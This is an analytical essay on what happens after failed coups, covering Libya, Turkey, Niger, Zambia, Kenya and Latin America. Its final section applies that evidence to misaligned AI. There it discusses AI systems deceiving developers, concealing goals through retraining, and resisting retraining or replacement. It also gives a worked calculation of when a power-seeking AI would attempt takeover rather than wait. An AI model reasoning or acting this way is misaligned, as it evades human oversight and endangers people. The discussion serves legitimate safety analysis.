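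In 1975 some members of the council joined other officers in a failed coup attempt. Gaddafi cut the council to five members and abolished it two years later. He stopped choosing soldiers for their professional skill and began to put members of his own tribe, and later his family, in sensitive security posts. His personalism score rose by 62 percent.

The next challenge came from outside the old council, when an air force unit at Tobruk rebelled in August 1980. Gaddafi needed East German military advisers to help crush the revolt. He responded by arming groups of supporters called revolutionary committees and by creating several forces to balance the regular army, including a brigade under one of his sons. In October 1993 members of the Warfalla, a tribe that had been his ally, took part in another failed coup. After that he trusted only his special guard to protect the regime.

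Gaddafi stayed in power until 2011, when he lost a civil war and was killed. His record fits the idea that failed coups strengthen dictators, but tighter control after the first attempt in 1975 didn't prevent others in 1980 and 1993. Different groups made these attempts, and there is no clear sign that the same people tried again. By 1993 Gaddafi had removed the 1975 plotters and surrounded himself with loyal units, but he had not seen the danger from an allied tribe.

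He also had to depend on fewer and fewer people. A ruler who trusts only his family, his tribe and one guard force is hard for an ordinary officer to overthrow. But everyone he excludes has less reason to defend him when a challenge comes from outside the regime.

### Turkey after July 2016

Early on 16 July 2016, during a coup attempt that killed at least 250 people, Turkish President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan publicly called it "a great gift from God" because it would lead to a purge of the armed forces. He blamed the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric and former ally living in the United States, who denied any involvement.

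After the failed coup of July 2016, Erdoğan imposed a state of emergency that lasted two years. By the coup's tenth anniversary, the state had detained some 390,000 people on terrorism or coup-related charges, according to figures from the Stockholm Center for Freedom, an advocacy group, cited in AFP's *July 15, 2016* (2026). Courts had convicted nearly 5,000 people of direct links to the coup and about 127,000 of ties to Gülen's movement. More than 127,000 people had lost public-sector jobs, including over 4,000 judges and prosecutors.

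Erdoğan strengthened his hold on power after Turkey's failed 2016 coup, even though the state detained about 78 people for each one convicted of direct involvement. Such a wide purge should frighten officers who did nothing, and some theories predict that it would provoke another coup. One possible reason he succeeded is that the purge had a recognisable target. Officers with no ties to Gülen could hope to be spared, and many stood to gain from the vacancies.

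The political scientist Ahmet Insel told AFP that the coup "sped up" Turkey's move from a parliamentary system to a system that concentrates power in the president, and that Erdoğan had shown authoritarian tendencies before. This is close to the pattern in the worldwide data, in which a failed coup pushes a ruler further and faster in a direction he may already have wanted to take.

Turkey is harder to fit with Easton and Siverson's result for democracies, because Erdoğan had won elections and still gained a great deal from surviving the 2016 coup attempt. Either Turkey was no longer democratic enough for the result to apply, or it is an exception. Erdoğan was able to rule by emergency decree for two years, which gave him many of a dictator's advantages.

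### When someone else gains

The person who defeats a coup may gain more than the ruler it was meant to remove, as Burhan did in Sudan in 2021. Yeltsin likewise gained more than Gorbachev from the failed Soviet coup of August 1991. Gorbachev returned to office but resigned that December.

In 1973, Colonel Nadhim Kazzar and others in Iraq's security department tried to overthrow President al-Bakr. Al-Bakr's deputy, Saddam Hussein, tightened his hold on the regime in the purges that followed and replaced al-Bakr as president in 1979. Iraq's personalism score rose as power became concentrated, but Saddam benefited more than al-Bakr did.

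Erdoğan and Gaddafi did not have this problem because neither had a rival at home who could claim to have saved him. The officers who arrested Bangura could have become a threat to Stevens, but he avoided this by bringing in foreign soldiers, giving command of the army to a loyal member of his own ethnic group, and paying the troops to accept the foreigners and their own disarmament.

A foreign rescuer can be safer than a domestic one, since he is less likely to want the presidency. But the ruler then depends on the foreigners staying. His officers may also conclude that he couldn't have won without foreign help, and see him as weak.

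### What a purge can't fix in Niger

Niger's ruler, Abdourahamane Tchiani, survived a coup attempt that began on the night of 28 August 2026. Mostly young soldiers took other troops hostage at Base 101, an air base at the airport in the capital, Niamey. They also tried to seize the presidential palace and the national television station, according to allAfrica's *Niger* (2026). The presidential guard struggled to retake the base until Russia's Africa Corps joined the fight on the ground and from the air, according to ABC News' *Niger's junta leader appoints new head of military following mutiny* (2026). Loyal forces and their Russian allies killed or captured dozens of the rebels.

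Powell and Thyne list the event as a coup attempt, but the rebels' aims remain uncertain. Journal du Mali's *Niger : la mutinerie qui a visé le cœur du pouvoir* (2026) cautioned a few days later that the public evidence did not yet show an organised plan to take power.

Tchiani began with the people at the top, dismissing General Moussa Salaou Barmou on 11 September without giving a reason. Barmou belonged to the junta and had headed the armed forces since the 2023 coup. He was soon reported to be under house arrest, according to Deutsche Welle's *Niger* (2026). An opponent of the regime told the broadcaster that the regime was also holding about 40 officers and sergeants, including the alleged leader, a Major Maïhati. The authorities also arrested two former ministers, without saying whether they suspected them of involvement. Moussa Kaka, a journalist who ran a private radio station, had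 been missing since 31 August.

Barmou's removal fits a pattern Goldring and Matthews found among 289 members of the elite in 32 ruling bodies. Dictators who had come to power by overthrowing a regime were generally reluctant to purge people from the army and security services, because they needed them against rebels and foreign enemies. They made an exception for the leading plotters in the original coup, who had shown that they were willing to overthrow a ruler.

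#### The soldiers he can't identify

Tchiani's main difficulty is that the revolt did not come from a faction of generals, so replacing generals would not address problems such as soldiers' lack of ammunition. The rebels complained of mounting losses to jihadist groups and of poor conditions. allAfrica's *Mali* (2026) describes Niger as having two armies. The presidential guard, which Tchiani led for twelve years, gets the best equipment and the safest postings, while the regular units suffer most of the deaths.

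It also does little to show who else might rebel. A European diplomat says in the Associated Press' *Inside 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) that some of the mutineers were trying to rally troops stationed outside the capital. Tchiani can punish those who came to Niamey, but he can't easily tell which other troops would have followed if the rebels had held out for another day.

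Soldiers had already shown their anger in 2025, when troops at Termit mutinied over supply shortages and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate, according to Ben Hammou's article for allAfrica. The same year, a junior officer confronted Barmou in person about the conduct of the war. Tchiani was already concentrating power at the time. He had made himself president until at least 2030, dissolved the political parties and promoted officers with personal ties to him, but having more personal control over the generals did not protect him from the lower ranks.

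A failed coup may still strengthen him against the generals. They have as much to fear as he does from a revolt by junior officers, who would probably sweep them all away. That could make them readier to accept his orders, as long as they don't think they will be the next to follow Barmou. Five days after the fighting began, however, Africa Intelligence's *Tiani holds precarious post-mutiny position* (2026) reported that the army was deeply divided. (French-language media spell his name Tiani.)

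#### The cost of searching harder

A ruler who can't identify his enemies can respond by arresting more people, but the leaders may still escape. After Zbiri's coup failed in Algeria in December 1967, he went into hiding and organised several attempts to assassinate Boumédiène before fleeing to Tunisia the following June. These were retries by the same man, but a dataset of coups would leave them out because he had switched to a method that needed fewer allies.

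Wider arrests also catch loyal officers and frighten others. According to allAfrica, Tchiani has so far moved more cautiously than his neighbours. The researcher Alex Thurston thinks Tchiani doesn't want to look afraid. Mali's rulers arrested two generals and more than fifty other soldiers after a reported coup attempt in August 2025, and forced several senior officers to retire that December.

Even a limited purge can weaken the army. The authorities blame the August revolt on a special forces battalion that the regime created and trained after 2023 to fight jihadists. The battalion has about a thousand members, according to the opponent who spoke to Deutsche Welle, and many serve in Tillabéri, where the revolt began. Tillabéri was the deadliest front in the central Sahel in 2025. If Tchiani arrests or sidelines the battalion's experienced officers, the units there will probably suffer heavier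 losses, and more soldiers will have the grievance that started the revolt.

Tchiani can rely on foreign protectors for now. Russia has between 200 and 300 fighters in Niger, about as many soldiers as Guinea sent to Stevens, and Thurston says Algeria's air force also helped in August. Stevens stayed in power for another fourteen years, but he did not face an insurgency on the edge of his capital, whereas jihadist attacks reached Niamey in January and June 2026.

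## Can concessions end a run of coup attempts?

A ruler who survives a coup attempt can give people fewer reasons to overthrow him, for example by legalising opposition parties or calling elections. Some countries have ended long runs of coups through electoral bargains. But dictators seldom respond to a failed coup with real reform, and most of the democracies that emerged soon after one had other causes. A few countries ended repeated coups through purges instead of concessions.

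### Why a dictator might choose reform

Thyne and Powell (2016) argue in *Coup d'état or Coup d'Autocracy* that a failed coup is a credible signal that a leader must reform to stay in power. People who risk their lives to remove a ruler show more serious discontent than people who only complain, and others may share it. The ruler can carry on and wait for the next attempt, or he can seek wider support by opening up the political system. He can choose to open it up without believing in democracy, as long as he thinks an election is less dangerous than another coup.

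Leaders' fates after losing office strengthen the argument. Dahl and Gleditsch (2023), in *Clouds with silver linings*, cite the political scientist Michael Miller's finding that 2 percent of leaders who leave office by regular means go to prison or die violently within a year, compared with 36.6 percent of those who lose it irregularly.

Suppose a dictator who refuses to reform has a 40 percent chance of losing power to a coup in the next few years. If he promises an election, that risk falls to 10 percent, but he has a 60 percent chance of losing the vote if it takes place. With Miller's figures, his prospects look like this.

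| | Refuses reform | Promises an election |
|---|---|---|
| Loses power to a coup | 40% | 10% |
| Loses the election | – | 54% |
| Stays in office | 60% | 36% |
| Prison or violent death | About 15% | About 5% |

Reform cuts a dictator's risk of prison or death by two-thirds, but he is also much more likely to lose office. It therefore makes sense only if he fears for his life more than he cares about ruling. The real reduction in risk is probably smaller, because leaders who lose elections tend to govern countries where it was already safe to lose.

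Thyne and Powell tested their argument on authoritarian regimes between 1950 and 2008. A failed coup in the previous three years roughly doubled the chance that a regime would democratise in a given year, and successful coups had almost the same effect. But that chance was low to begin with. If it were normally 2 percent, doubling it would still leave a 96 percent chance of another year of dictatorship. Thyne and Powell accept that bad outcomes are far more common.

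### The thirteen transitions

Powell and colleagues later challenged his own result by re-examining the 13 transitions to democracy that had followed failed coups in the original data and checking what else had happened around the same time.

| How the previous ruler had lost power | Transitions |
|---|---|
| A successful coup | Argentina 1973, Portugal 1976, Ghana 1979, Bolivia 1982, Haiti 1990, Mali 1992 |
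| Some other way, such as protests or assassination | Venezuela 1958, Dominican Republic 1962, Philippines 1987, Panama 1989, Peru 2001 |
| Still in office until the transition | Zambia 1991, Madagascar 1992 |

Thyne and Powell's argument depends on a dictator surviving a coup attempt and then reforming out of fear. In eleven of the thirteen cases, the dictator's removal is a simpler explanation. In the Philippines, for example, Marcos had already fled when a coup attempt against his successor, Aquino, failed in July 1986.

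Mali's failed coup in July 1991 was an attempt to stop a transition to democracy. That March, after the regime had killed about 300 protesters, officers under Amadou Toumani Touré had overthrown President Moussa Traoré and begun preparing for elections. The interior minister, Lamine Diabira, then tried to seize power. Touré said the plotters objected to handing the government to elected civilians. The coup failed, and Malians elected a civilian president in 1992. Someone who looked only at the dates might credit the failed coup for the transition.

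The way researchers date transitions makes this mistake easy. Thyne and Powell counted a country as democratic once it reached +6 on Polity, a scale that runs from −10 to +10. A country usually reaches that score at the end of a process that has taken years, so a coup attempt partway through appears to come before the transition. In Madagascar, President Didier Ratsiraka had already lifted censorship and scheduled elections when a small group took over a radio station on 29 July 1992. The group were followers of a radical preacher, so the event may not meet the usual definition of a coup attempt.

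Only Zambia is left as a plausible case of a dictator who reformed because of a failed coup. This seriously weakens the original finding. If failed coups doubled the chance of a transition, about half of the thirteen transitions would have happened anyway, so wrongly crediting six or seven to failed coups would be enough to create the whole effect. However, the list of transitions depends on how researchers measure democracy, and another common measure would have given 23. Powell and colleagues also traced only African cases in detail.

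They conclude that a failed coup usually strengthens the political trend already under way in a country. Reformers can use it to identify and remove their opponents, just as dictators do. Burkina Faso's interim government had already scheduled an election when Diendéré tried to stop it in September 2015. His failure let parliament disband the presidential guard, the unit most likely to wreck the transition, and voters elected a new president that November.

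### Zambia and Kenya

Zambia's failed coup came when President Kenneth Kaunda was already making concessions. He had allowed no party but his own for 17 years. Cuts to food subsidies set off nationwide protests, and by 29 June 1990 the security forces had arrested more than 500 people and killed nearly 30. Kaunda promised a referendum on whether to keep one-party rule. Early the next morning, soldiers announced on the radio that they had taken power, and crowds came out to celebrate.

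The coup failed, but Kaunda then dropped the referendum and moved straight to a multiparty election in 1991, which he lost heavily. Powell and colleagues accept that the attempt helped to change his policy. It had shown him, among other things, how many people in the capital were glad to see him go. But the protests had won a concession from him before the coup attempt began.

Rather than offer concessions, the government of Kenya's President Daniel arap Moi amended the constitution in June 1982 to make the ruling party, KANU, the only legal one. On 1 August, junior members of the air force seized the airport, the central bank and the national broadcaster. They accused Moi of corruption and of eroding civil rights. They were badly organised and had little strategy, looting broke out, and loyal troops defeated them within a day.

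Moi dismissed and arrested the heads of the air force, the police and the paramilitary police, and replaced them with men he trusted. He detained opposition politicians and went after critics in the press and the universities. His most important target was Charles Njonjo, a powerful minister and former ally who had overseen much of the internal security system. From December 1982, Moi's supporters in cabinet and parliament hinted that Njonjo was a traitor. He lost his cabinet post, his party membership and his seat in parliament, and faced a judicial inquiry.

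In September 1983 Moi held an early election to clear Njonjo's allies out of parliament. Only KANU members could stand, and party officials openly backed challengers to the men Moi wanted gone. The election was not a concession, because Moi could not lose anything by it.

#### How far the path explains the outcome

Zambia and Kenya both fit the claim that failed coups speed up existing trends, but the claim is hard to test because researchers have to decide what the trend was. In Zambia, it could be Kaunda's 17 years of one-party rule or his recent promise of a referendum. If he had responded to the coup attempt with a crackdown, researchers could have chosen one-party rule as the trend, and the case would still have fit the claim.

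Sudan is a clear exception. Shortly before Burhan's coup, Powell and Ben Hammou pointed out in *Failed coups but successful transition* (UCF Global Perspectives, 2021) that failed coups are often part of democratisation, even where it succeeds. The failed coup in September should have helped Sudan's civilians remove their enemies, but Burhan, who controlled the army, was one of those enemies. In Burkina Faso, by contrast, the regular army had sided with the protesters against Diendéré. Whether a failed coup helps reformers seems to depend on whose side the remaining soldiers are on.

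Dahl and Gleditsch instead attribute the divergence between countries to whether there is a mass protest movement. A dictator who faces only disloyal officers can purge them or buy them off. If crowds are also in the streets, he may need allies outside the regime, and he can't be sure that a divided army will obey an order to shoot. Dahl and Gleditsch used the exact dates of coups and political changes, which avoids some of the timing problems in the earlier work. They found that a change towards either democracy or autocracy became more likely after a coup attempt. Protest movements were associated with democratic change, and a coup nearly doubled that effect.

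Without mass protest, successful coups tended to make countries more autocratic, but failed coups had no systematic effect in that direction. This can be true even if, as Timoneda and colleagues found, dictators gain personal power after a failed coup. A dictator who takes over army promotions from his generals gains personal power, but if the country was already a closed dictatorship, its democracy score may not change.

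Protest also explains Zambia and Kenya well, since Kaunda faced a mass movement and Moi did not. It explains Burundi less well. In May 2015 officers tried to overthrow President Pierre Nkurunziza, who was seeking a third term despite weeks of street protests. The coup failed, and his government purged Tutsi soldiers and destroyed the independent news media. Protest may make a ruler more likely to reform after a failed coup, but it doesn't guarantee reform.

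### Whether democracy stops the attempts

Coup attempts may continue even if a dictator accepts democracy after a failed coup. Several of the thirteen new democracies faced another attempt soon afterwards, including Aquino's in the Philippines and Limann's in Ghana. Argentina's armed forces took power again in 1976, and soldiers removed Haiti's elected president in 1991.

In other countries, concessions were followed by long periods without coups. Portugal has had no coup attempt since its transition, Mali went two decades without a coup, and Bolivia had no attempts between 1984 and 2019. Zambia's record is mixed. In October 1997 soldiers seized the state radio station and announced a coup, but it collapsed within hours. Kenya has also had no coup attempt since 1982, though Moi chose repression rather than concessions.

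A single election changes who governs, but it may leave the losers with nothing to gain from waiting for the next one. *Breaking Out of the Coup Trap* found that open political competition ends cycles of coups in Latin America. Such competition requires rules that last beyond one election. Fabrice Lehoucq, who co-wrote the study, has since examined how countries establish it.

### How Latin American countries got out

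Lehoucq (2026), in *The Coup Trap in Latin America*, uses new data on more than 320 coup attempts in 18 countries between 1900 and 2014. Slightly less than half of the attempts removed the president. He argues that the formal and informal rules of political competition decide whether a country falls into the coup trap. In his account, coalitions of officers and civilians usually carry out coups, so he asks why civilian politicians help soldiers overthrow a president instead of waiting to defeat him in an election.

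Suppose that an opposition party values the presidency at 100 and would lose 50 if it backed a failed coup. If the party has a 40 percent chance of winning a fair election, waiting for the election is worth 40, and backing a coup is worthwhile only if the coup's chance of success is above 60 percent. If the president rigs every election, waiting is worth nothing, and the coup needs only a 33 percent chance. Rigging elections therefore makes it easier for ambitious officers to find civilian allies.

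Six countries escaped repeated coup attempts by two different routes. In Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Uruguay, civilian-led coalitions survived attacks on their authority and then negotiated what Lehoucq calls electoral *salidas*, or exits. In Mexico and Nicaragua, rulers purged their rivals from the security forces, exiled or co-opted civilian opponents, and built dictatorships that lasted for decades.

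Mexico's escape from repeated coup attempts lasted. The working paper *Coups and regimes* lists none there since 1950, compared with 20 in Argentina, and Mexico's ruling party gave up the presidency peacefully after losing an election in 2000. Nicaragua's dictatorship, like Gaddafi's, had protected itself better against its own officers than against other threats, and it fell to a revolution in 1979.

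Elections could also fail to prevent coups. In 1973 General Augusto Pinochet overthrew Chile's elected president, Salvador Allende. The same year, Uruguay's elected president carried out a self-coup, closing congress with the army's backing. Fair elections give the losers a reason to wait, but that reason weakens if they fear what the winner will do before the next vote.

#### What the model gets right and wrong

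Lehoucq used an event history model to estimate how likely a president was to lose power to a coup at a given time. Such statistical models track how the risk of an event changes over time and with changing conditions. He reports that the model correctly predicted 80 percent of the successful coups, and he used memoirs, interviews and newspapers to check whether those coups had happened for the reasons his theory gives.

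Half of the coups the model missed came in the first decades of the twentieth century, when officers were reviving the coup as a way to replace presidents. A model that relies on a country's recent experience of coups would predict such cases poorly, because there had been few recent coups. The other half grew out of fierce conflicts between presidents and legislatures, often between left and right. The 1973 coup in Chile followed a conflict that was both between president and legislature and between left and right.

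Even with a success rate of 80 percent, the model could give mostly false warnings. Eighteen countries over 115 years amount to roughly 2,000 country-years, which included about 155 successful coups. If the model flagged 80 percent of those coups and one in five of the years without one, it would give about 124 correct warnings and 370 false ones, so three in four would be wrong. A model can also be more accurate on the coups used to build it than on new ones.

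When Lehoucq looked into the model's false alarms, he found what he calls an "atmosphere of crisis", in which people widely expected an unpopular president to fall soon. Plotters took advantage of such moments, but whether they succeeded also depended on skill and luck. Some of the false alarms may have been years with a failed coup, since the model predicts only successful ones.

This fits Singh's view that officers join the side they expect to win. If everybody thinks the president is finished, a plotter has less persuading to do, and a president who survives one attempt may still look finished. Repeated attempts could then come from a shared expectation that persists after any particular group of plotters is gone. This account is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a coup in a high-risk year confirms the model, while a high-risk year without a coup can be interpreted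 as a crisis that happened not to end in one. Testing the idea would require measuring the atmosphere of crisis in advance, for example from newspapers, and comparing years the model flagged with years it did not.

### What concessions and purges cost

Concessions can make waiting more attractive to some people and less attractive to others. An officer who would gain 100 from a successful coup and lose 100 from a failed one needs a 50 percent chance of success if he is safe when he waits. If a promised election gives his political allies a fair chance of power, which is worth 30 to him, he needs 65 percent. But an officer who expects an elected government to dismiss or prosecute him, like one who fears a purge, may act on a 30 percent chance. Diabira in Mali and Diendéré in Burkina Faso both attempted coups when an election was coming.

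If a ruler makes concessions just after a coup attempt, officers may learn that even a failed coup brings results. Suppose that plotters gain 100 if they succeed and lose 100 if they fail. If reforms worth 40 to them follow a failure, their loss falls to 60, and the chance of success they need to make an attempt worthwhile drops from 50 to about 38 percent. Pardons for individual plotters carry a similar risk. A ruler can reduce the risk by making concessions to people who stayed out of the coup, such as opposition parties, while still punishing those who took part.

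A ruler can also take concessions back. In September 1991, facing pressure for democracy in Zaire, Mobutu appointed his long-time opponent Étienne Tshisekedi as prime minister, then sacked him a month later. Opponents who expect such a reversal have little reason to call off their plans, and those who trust the ruler may lose their best chance to act. An election the ruler could lose is a more convincing concession, but it may remove him from office, as it did Kaunda.

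A successful purge keeps the ruler in power, but ordinary people may suffer as a result. Kenya had no further coup attempts, but the decade after 1982 was the most authoritarian since its independence.

The six Latin American cases can't show whether purges or concessions work better, because both groups of countries used some of each. The rulers of Mexico and Nicaragua purged their armies but also gave rival politicians a share of the benefits. The civilians in the other four countries negotiated only after surviving attacks, so they already had enough force on their side to defeat rebels. Burkina Faso also used both methods, holding an election and disbanding the guard within a few months. In these cases, purges dealt with the soldiers who could carry out a coup, and concessions or co-optation dealt with the civilians who might have supported one.

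Comparing rulers who made concessions with rulers who didn't would also be misleading. A strong ruler can refuse, while a weak one gives way because he has few other options. If the weak ruler then falls, the concession will look like the cause even if it delayed his fall. Moi faced a disorganised group of junior airmen, while Kaunda faced opposition from much of the country. If they had swapped methods, Moi might have survived reform and Kaunda might have fallen sooner.

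The choice therefore depends on whether the failed coup revealed narrow or widespread discontent. If only one faction was discontented, a ruler can remove it and keep most of his power. If discontent runs through the army and the public, as it did in Zambia, new plotters will keep appearing, and he can't purge them all. An electoral bargain may then protect the government even from plotters determined to try again, because the politicians they would need as partners have a better way to win power.

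## How far does the evidence on coups apply to an AI that seeks power?

The evidence on coups is a better guide to how people would respond to a failed AI takeover attempt than to what would follow a successful one, which might leave people unable to fight back. It also helps explain why an AI system with little to lose might act despite poor odds. But developers can copy and retrain AI systems, which makes it harder to tell a retry from a recurrence.

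The concern is *misaligned* systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Control over money, computers and people helps with almost any goal, so a capable system might seek it whatever its goal was. Saying that a system "wants" something describes its behaviour and need not imply feelings. A chess program, for example, defends its pieces as if it wanted to win.

### How a failed attempt could protect people

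The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that early failures might alert people while AI systems are still easy to stop, although he doubts that warnings alone would be enough. He reasons that weak systems are more likely than strong ones to misbehave where someone will catch them. People would then see systems lie to their developers or break out of test environments before any system could do lasting harm. Worse incidents might follow, such as theft or the seizure of infrastructure, but they could lead companies to recall products and governments to pass laws or sign treaties. A frightening enough failure might even bring a worldwide ban on some kinds of automated system.

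The online essay *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* predicts a large public reaction if an AI company causes a major disaster, because people would have somebody to blame. Its main example is the 1979 meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. No deaths were conclusively linked to the accident, but activists then won rules so strict that new American plants stopped making economic sense. The response to an AI disaster might be clumsy, like the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

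Companies also release AI systems in a long series, each more capable than the last. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, an online debate about a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, an alignment researcher argues that dangerous tendencies would therefore show up in smaller failures first. To stay hidden, the systems would have to conceal their aims perfectly while still failing at other tasks, which the researcher finds very unlikely. The researcher accepts, however, that people might explain the smaller failures away.

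Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, criticises the same book for sometimes assuming that society would barely react. In the book's takeover story, the AI system can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its developers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. Kraus thinks these assumptions were already unrealistic in 2025 and would be even less plausible by the time AI was that capable.

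Research on failed coups gives some support to the hopeful view, since dictators who survive one and stay in office usually tighten their control of the army within two years. But a dictator reacts quickly because the plotters tried to remove him personally and he can give orders to the police. No single person has both that motive and that power over AI. If a system at one company tried to seize power, rival companies might be alarmed or might see a chance to get ahead. This comparison is an inference, because writers on AI warning shots mostly take their examples from pandemics, nuclear accidents and climate change.

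### Why the reaction could be weak

Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks warnings would achieve little. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), he uses COVID-19 as a test case. After the pandemic, it should have been easy to ban experiments that make viruses deadlier or more contagious, since few researchers do this work and no large industry depends on it. Governments did not ban it, and some kept funding it. AI has far more money behind it, so Soares expects governments to do even less about AI.

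One pandemic is weak evidence about governments in general. People who replied to Soares pointed out that nuclear weapons have spread slowly and that governments have destroyed most chemical weapons. But chemical weapons had lost much of their military value, and the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. AI is harder to give up because it is useful and profitable. Another reply questioned the focus on governments, since a warning shot could also lead to more safety research and persuade companies to apply it.

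Developers may also learn little from a warning because they don't know what caused it. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI with the Apollo programme in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers traced it to a probable cause, a worn wire near a leaky coolant line, and built a safer spacecraft. When an AI system misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. The public may also get used to failures if each escape attempt is only slightly more competent than the last, since no single attempt would seem newsworthy.

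According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), a warning changes policy only if it comes in time, makes a sudden and strong impression, surprises people, looks like the work of AI, and turns people against further AI development. Somebody must also have a workable policy ready. A pandemic that a terrorist started with AI's help might not meet these conditions, because the virus could look natural and people might want more AI to help fight it.

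The same article compares two cyberattacks. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security community. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, never reached the pipeline's control systems, but it led to shortages and panic buying. People seem to react more to disruption in their own lives than to evidence of what an attacker can do.

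A failed coup is an unusually clear warning. It is sudden and easy to attribute, and the ruler already knows how to carry out a purge. The power that rulers gain after failed coups may therefore overstate how strongly people would respond to an AI incident that experts interpret in different ways. Nigeria's alleged plot of 2025 may be a closer match, since many Nigerians doubted that it was real. But governments have reasons to exaggerate plots, while Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers have reasons to play down alarming evidence.

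### The first attempt that could succeed

Yudkowsky and Soares have a more basic objection to relying on warning shots. Even if people reacted well to every failure, they would be learning from systems that were too weak to win. The two writers worry most about a *superintelligence*, an AI that surpasses people at almost every mental task. They think it would give no warning because it would not make a clumsy early attempt.

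An AI system that behaves well when a takeover would fail has shown little about what it would do when a takeover would work. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* illustrates this with a co-worker named Bob. In the example, you are thinking of making Bob the dictator of your country, and you first test him as mock dictator of your town. He may behave well only because the townspeople can still throw him out.

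General Burhan defended Sudan's government against a coup attempt in September 2021, then led a coup himself five weeks later, when he had a good chance of success. An AI's loyal behaviour might also be a poor guide to what it would do with a good chance of seizing power. That is an inference from human behaviour, and one general's case can't show how often this kind of loyalty breaks down.

Carlsmith accepts part of the argument. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, he defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as, roughly, the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying. Once a system has this advantage, people depend on its motives for their safety and can't learn from a mistake. But they can learn from lesser failures beforehand. Engineers landed people on the moon on the first try because they had practised in safer conditions that were similar enough. Carlsmith also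 thinks people should try to keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system, so that none gains such an advantage.

Kraus doubts there will be a clean break between systems that are safe to study and systems that could end human control. If AI improves gradually, safety methods that work on one generation might need only small changes for the next. A participant in the online debate replies that a system with a 95 percent chance of success is in a new situation even if its abilities grew smoothly, because it has a reason to act that weaker systems mostly lacked.

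An AI system's failures may teach developers how to detect lies and secure their computers, and those lessons may still work on stronger systems. But a system that behaved well only because it expected to lose could pass every test until it expected to win. A comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* makes a similar point, that the usual worry is that developers may fail to train an AI system to respect the law the first time they build one that is both motivated to take over and likely to succeed, not that such training is impossible.

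A ruler learns most about the kind of plotter who has just failed, but the next challengers may come from other groups, as Gaddafi's did. Similarly, developers who protect themselves against one kind of AI system may be no better prepared for the next kind, a risk that these writers do not discuss.

### Who would try again?

After a second coup attempt, investigators can often tell whether the same person was behind it. It could be much harder to tell whether the same AI was behind a second attempt, because developers can run many copies of a model, retrain it or build a new model from it. The table matches five possibilities with the closest cases in the history of coups. These matches are rough analogies and don't come from any source.

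| Who makes the next attempt | Nearest case among coups | Retry or recurrence? |
|---|---|---|
| The same system, after escaping | Honasan, who escaped from a prison ship and joined another attempt | Retry |
| Another copy of the same model | The allies who freed Rawlings | Retry, if the copies act as one group |
| A retrained version | None | Retry only if the old goal survived |
| A later model with similar goals | The Haitian units that rebelled three days after their former commanders failed | Recurrence, though it serves the same cause |
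| An unrelated system with other goals | Burhan in Sudan | Recurrence |

Retraining an AI system has no close parallel in coups, because a ruler can jail an officer or buy him off but can't rewrite what he wants. Developers can try to rewrite an AI system's goals, and if they succeed, they remove the threat without losing the system. But they may fail without noticing. Carlsmith gives the example of a system penalised for lying, which may learn to avoid only the lies its developers can detect. The system would then still have its old goal and be better at concealing it.

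A coup plotter usually remembers why he failed, but if developers restored a copy of an AI from before its attempt, the copy would know nothing about the attempt and might make the same mistake. Later models could still learn from the failure if their training text included accounts of it. Nigerian officers can now read how the army lured Colonel Ma'aji to the barracks, and a future model might similarly read how its developers caught an earlier one. This is speculation, but it suggests that publishing the details of a failed attempt can do harm as well as good.

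### What failure would cost an AI system

In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith lists the factors that would affect an AI system's choice of whether to seek power. Most match those in the threshold formula for coup plotters, such as the chance of success, how bad failure would be and the value of the best alternative. He adds the system's objections to what it would have to do to take over, such as deceiving or hurting people. A system that could take over easily, by many different routes, could find one it did not object to and would have little reason to fear failure. A weaker system would have more to weigh, so developers could discourage it by making failure more likely or the alternative more attractive.

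Failed plotters risk prison and death. An AI system may not care about its own survival as a person does, but if it is shut down or retrained, it can no longer pursue its goal. It may face the same loss if it waits. *Can the AI afford to wait?* notes that developers may change an AI's goals during training or abandon the model for a better one. *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?* adds that developers may discard an AI after testing, and that the more capable systems they are working on are unlikely to share its particular goals.

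Such a system would be in a more extreme version of Idi Amin's position in 1971, when he expected to lose his command. If it is certain to lose as much by waiting as by failing, the threshold formula puts the required chance of success at zero, so any attempt is better than none, provided the system has no objection to making one.

Suppose that a system has a 10 percent chance of taking over now. In a year its chance would be 50 percent, but there is a 90 percent chance that its developers will have retrained or replaced it by then. If it waits, its chance of ever succeeding is

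10% × 50% = 5%,

so it does better by acting now. It should wait only if its chance of lasting the year unchanged is above 20 percent, which is today's chance of success divided by next year's. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that a failed attempt costs no more than replacement.

If this reasoning is right, developers who replace their models often may provoke more attempts, though from systems that are less likely to succeed. Those attempts would be useful warnings. Keeping the same model for years might lead to fewer attempts, but any that came might be from a stronger system. Developers could also promise to preserve a model instead of deleting it, so that it would lose less by waiting. But the promise would work only if the model believed it, just as Mobutu's opponents had to decide whether his concessions would last.

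A system may also be patient if it expects later models to share its goals, because it then loses little if one of them replaces it. The alignment researcher in the online debate doubts this will happen, because a model would have to care only about taking over, identify with models that do not exist yet, and lie low for several generations until one of them could act.

Other AI systems may never seek power. Carlsmith argues that many of the tasks people want AI to do are too short to give a system a reason to gather resources. Research on coups can't help predict whether a system will seek power, because lists of coup attempts include only people who had already decided to make one.

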